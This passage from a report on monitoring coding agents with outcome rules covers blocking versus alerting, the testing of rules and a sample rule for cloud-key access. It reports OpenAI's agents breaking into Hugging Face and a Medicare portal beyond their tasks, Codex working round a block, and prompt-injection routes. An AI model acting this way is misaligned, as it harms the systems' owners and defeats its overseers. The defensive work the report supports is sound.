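Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different agents in mind. Rozen's examples are company services with a narrow job, and a baseline seems reasonable for those. A coding agent may work on a website in the morning and a cloud deployment in the afternoon, so a baseline broad enough to cover both would also cover many attacks. Both companies sell monitoring products, and neither gives error rates that would settle the disagreement.

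Baselines also go out of date. Rozen's solution is to accept gradual changes that accompany a software deployment and treat sudden changes without one as suspicious. This could cause false alarms when a model provider updates its model, because the agent's behaviour might change without any deployment by the customer. It could also miss an attack that arrives as a deployment, like the unauthorised version of Cline that developers installed as an ordinary update. If an attacker is active during the learning period, the software may also learn the attack as normal behaviour.

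For a coding agent, a learned list of network hosts may be more useful than a full baseline. The list could supply the approved hosts for the rule that combines a sensitive read with a connection. An incomplete list would do less harm there than in a baseline that flags every new host, because an unfamiliar host would matter only if the agent had recently opened a key.

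## Acting on an alert and testing the rules

An outcome rule might fire only after the outcome has happened. How much that matters depends on how early the company can act and on whether it can undo the outcome.

### Before, during and after the action

A check before an action holds the request until the rule returns a verdict. Prempti does this for tool calls, and some kernel monitors can block attempts to open a file. When the check blocks an action, the forbidden outcome never happens, so the rule is matching an attempt.

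Software can stop an attack midway when the harm takes several steps. In the failing-test attack, the agent reads the key and then sends it, so freezing the agent after the read can still prevent the theft. But the agent in Sysdig's captured session took only about two seconds per loop, so it could have read a key in one loop and sent it in the next. A person can't respond that fast, so the freeze has to be automatic. Help Net Security reports that Sysdig's AI Defense, for example, kills the process if a forbidden action gets past its first check. Even then, the harness may already have sent the file's contents to the model provider in the next prompt.

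A company that finds an attack afterwards can only repair the damage, and some damage is permanent.

| What the agent did | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a source file | Restore the earlier version | Effects of any program that used the changed file |
| Deleted a folder | Restore the backup | Loss of work since the backup |
| Created an account or a scheduled job | Delete it | Whatever it did in the meantime |
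| Sent a cloud key to an attacker | Replace the key | Whatever the attacker did with it first |
| Sent out source code or customer data | Warn the people affected | The disclosure |

### What a false alarm costs

When a rule only alerts, a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. If the rule blocks the action, a false alarm also interrupts a developer's work, and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, as Codex did when Sophos blocked its download. Developers whose work is wrongly blocked too often may switch the monitor off.

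Blocking is most useful where an alert would come too late. Let *p* be the rule's precision, *L* the loss from a successful attack, *s* the share of that loss that a response to an alert would prevent, and *D* the extra cost of a false block compared with a false alert. If a block always stops the attack, blocking is better than alerting when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + (1 − *s*)*L*).

Suppose an attack costs $20,000 and a false block costs $40 more than a false alert. If the agent changed a file that has a backup, responding to an alert might prevent 99% of the loss, so blocking is worthwhile only if the rule's precision is above about 17%. If the agent sends a key within seconds, responding might prevent only 20% of the loss, so blocking is worthwhile at any precision above 0.25%.

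With the invented figures used earlier, a rule that fires on every sensitive read had a precision of 0.01%, which is too low to justify blocking even here. Giving agents their own limited keys raised it to 10%, which is easily enough. But the formula assigns the same cost to every false block, and the hundredth may cost far more than $40 if it leads a team to remove the monitor. That is a good reason to start with alerts only, as both Grasso and Sysdig recommend, and to turn on blocking after adjusting the rule to fit ordinary work.

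### Two incidents without an outside attacker

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face and into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. No outsider had misled the agents in either case. The incidents show how long detection and attribution can take.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | July 11–13 | June 19, at about 4–5 a.m. in eastern Australia |
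| The victim finds out | Earlier in the week of its July 16 disclosure | September 11, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
| OpenAI finds out | July 19 | By August 12 |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| What revealed it | Related security signals at Hugging Face, then an alert at OpenAI | OpenAI's review of past agent runs |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages, and looked for the answers there. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board came from those 198. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

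The attack moved quickly. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset built to make a Hugging Face server reveal its settings. The server returned them three minutes later, and working credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after that. Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they gained administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that several signals together revealed the intrusion, and credits the discovery to an anomaly-detection system that uses a language model to sort security signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account of the company's later report, several monitoring layers had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since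 changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's own alert on July 19 was for unusual identity-related requests by its package server. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack, and this overlap connected the two investigations.

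OpenAI had missed an earlier chance on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Knowing the agent's task usually helps analysts dismiss false alarms, but here it made a real warning look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

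The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, took full control of the machine hosting the package server and created an administrator account. OpenAI now aims to page its teams within 30 minutes of an alert, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under those limits, the pause on July 19 would have come by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

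Repairs can also fail if the attacker keeps a way to create new access. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found that key in the server's stored files and made themselves a new administrator token. Deleting individual accounts would not have prevented this.

The Medicare incident began when OpenAI asked the model a routine research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company's explanation quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model found a way to run commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

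*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that no alarm at Services Australia revealed the access, and that the Australian prime minister said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI discovered the access by reviewing billions of its agent runs, and could attribute it immediately because the logs were its own.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12 but took another four weeks to email Services Australia, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but IT-Online reports that OpenAI later listed credentials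 among the things the model retrieved. This matters because an agency that believes its credentials are safe has little reason to replace them.

A classifier looking for hostile instructions would not have flagged a question about skin medicines. At Hugging Face, the agents influenced one another through notes, so a monitor that read those notes might have helped. An outcome rule doesn't require a hostile prompt or a motive. It could fire when an isolated test agent reaches the internet, or when a server that processes datasets starts a shell. The server rule would have to work without identifying an agent, because the agents were controlling Hugging Face's machines remotely.

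The incidents provide only limited evidence for outcome rules. Signals from anomaly detection, rather than from a short list of forbidden effects, revealed the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, Elastic compared its rules with the public descriptions and recommended rules on credential files and unusual destinations, but it does not claim to cover everything the agents did. OpenAI reports, also in hindsight, that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

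### Testing on unfamiliar attacks

A fair test uses attacks that the rule's author has not worked with. It also has to vary the attack vector and the implementation separately, because a rule may still detect an attack after one kind of change but not the other.

For the credential-file rule, the author could work with attacks that arrive in a project file and make the agent print the key with a shell command or open the credential file with the harness's file tool. A colleague withholds attacks that arrive through the agent's memory or a tool description, and attacks in which the agent searches a whole folder or writes a program to read the file. Once the rule is finished, the colleague stages every combination of arrival route and reading method on disposable machines with fake keys. The table gives invented results, with 20 attacks in each cell.

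| | Familiar implementations | New implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar vector | 20 caught | 11 caught |
| New vectors | 19 caught | 10 caught |

Recall falls by roughly half when the implementation changes, but stays almost the same when only the vector does. A test that varied only the vector would have shown 39 of 40 attacks caught and would not have revealed this drop. If the author then uses the missed attacks to improve the rule, the next test needs new attacks, because the rule has already been adjusted to the old ones.

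The colleague needs something other than the monitor under test, such as a log on the disposable machine, to confirm that each attack worked. If the agent ignores the planted passage, no file opens and the rule has nothing to catch, so the session should not count as a miss. Testers can avoid such wasted sessions by scripting the agent's tool calls, but a script won't vary its steps as much as a real agent would.

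Feffer describes a calculator that could help choose the implementations. It estimates which known implementations a set of detection rules covers, but it is designed around Windows logs. Because it analyses the text of the rules, it can't replace staged attacks.

Test results should give recall separately for each outcome, such as opening the credential file, obtaining a key by any route and sending the key out, because a rule that reliably detects the first can still miss many cases of the second. For missed attacks, it also helps to note whether the monitor failed to record the event or the rule failed to match it, since the fixes are different.

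To measure false alarms, the company can replay several weeks of ordinary agent sessions through the rule. The sessions should include deployments, folder searches and tests that use the cloud account, but not the sessions the rule's author used to write the exceptions. A replay is enough for a rule that only alerts. If the rule blocks actions, the company also needs a trial with live agents, because a recorded session doesn't show what the agent would have done after a block.

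### What 33 successes can establish

Elastic's rule for the printing flaw caught all 33 attempts. If a rule's true miss rate is *q* and the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *q* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *q*)³³ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 8.7%.

A rule that misses 8.7% of attacks would still catch every attack in one such test out of 20. For larger tests, 3/*n* approximates the limit well.

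| Independent trials, no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The independence condition is hard to meet. If Elastic's 33 attempts only repeated its two scenarios, the first row is closer to the truth. The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack that the trials represent.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. If a rule raises none in 1,000 independent ordinary sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a month might get 30 false alarms, more than the 20 attacks in the earlier example.

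### A complete rule for the failing-test example

The rule below covers the agent's attempt to read the cloud key. It assumes a kernel monitor that can refuse to open a file.

```
RULE: An agent opens a cloud key

AGENT
  Mark each process that starts from a listed agent program.
  Mark each child of a marked process as it starts.
  Mark each job that a marked process schedules.

FILE
  KEY_FILES = all paths where the company has found a cloud key

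CONDITION
  A marked process asks to open a file in KEY_FILES,
  by any name or link.

The exception applies only when three conditions all hold. The process must be the company's deployment tool, run from a folder that only administrators can change. The developer must have approved this exact deployment, in a record that the agent cannot change. A firewall must let the process reach only the company's cloud account.

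The response to an alert is to refuse to open the file, freeze the session's marked processes, save the records, and page a responder. Unless the responder shows within 30 minutes that the request was harmless, the next steps are to end the session, replace the key if any process read it, and search the cloud account's log for uses of the key.

TEST CASES
  Must fire when:
    the harness's file tool opens the key
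    a program that the agent wrote opens the key
    a search of the whole home folder opens the key
    a scheduled job opens the key after the agent exits
    the deployment tool opens the key without approval
    a project script opens the key during a deployment
  Must not fire when:
    the deployment tool opens the key with approval
    the developer opens the key without using an agent
    the agent fixes a test that needs no key
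  Known misses:
    the agent gets a key from the metadata service
    the failing test prints the key
```

Testers should run each case in which the rule must fire three times, once with the attacker's passage in a project file, once with it in the agent's memory and once with it in a tool description. That gives 18 combinations. The test list should also include the cases the rule is known to miss, so that nobody assumes it catches every way of getting a key. The connection to an unknown host needs a separate rule.

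The exception requires a firewall because, when the file opens, the monitor can't predict where the deployment tool will connect. The exception covers only the deployment tool, not the programs it starts, because an agent may have edited a script that runs during the deployment.

Harmless folder searches will probably cause the most false alarms. Setting the agent's search tool to skip the key folder would prevent many of them without adding an exception to the rule. The company can leave out the refusal and the freeze during the first weeks, when the rule only alerts.

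Changes in the company's own systems are the main reason to revise the rule.

| Change | Part to revise |
|---|---|
| Developers adopt another coding agent | The list of agent programs |
| A new tool server runs as a separate process | The way the monitor marks agents |
| The company stores keys in a new place | The list of key files |
| An ordinary task now needs the cloud account | The exception, unless a limited key will do |
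| Attackers find new wording for an injection | Usually nothing |

An agent can pick up a new skill or connection partway through a job, as Help Net Security notes in its report on Sysdig. A tool inventory updated once a quarter may therefore be out of date within a day. It would be safer for the harness to report each new tool and for the company to rerun the test cases when one appears.

The company can check the prediction in the last row by recording why it changes the rule each time. If new wording is often the reason, part of the condition probably describes how the attack reaches the agent or which command the agent uses, and the author should rewrite that part.
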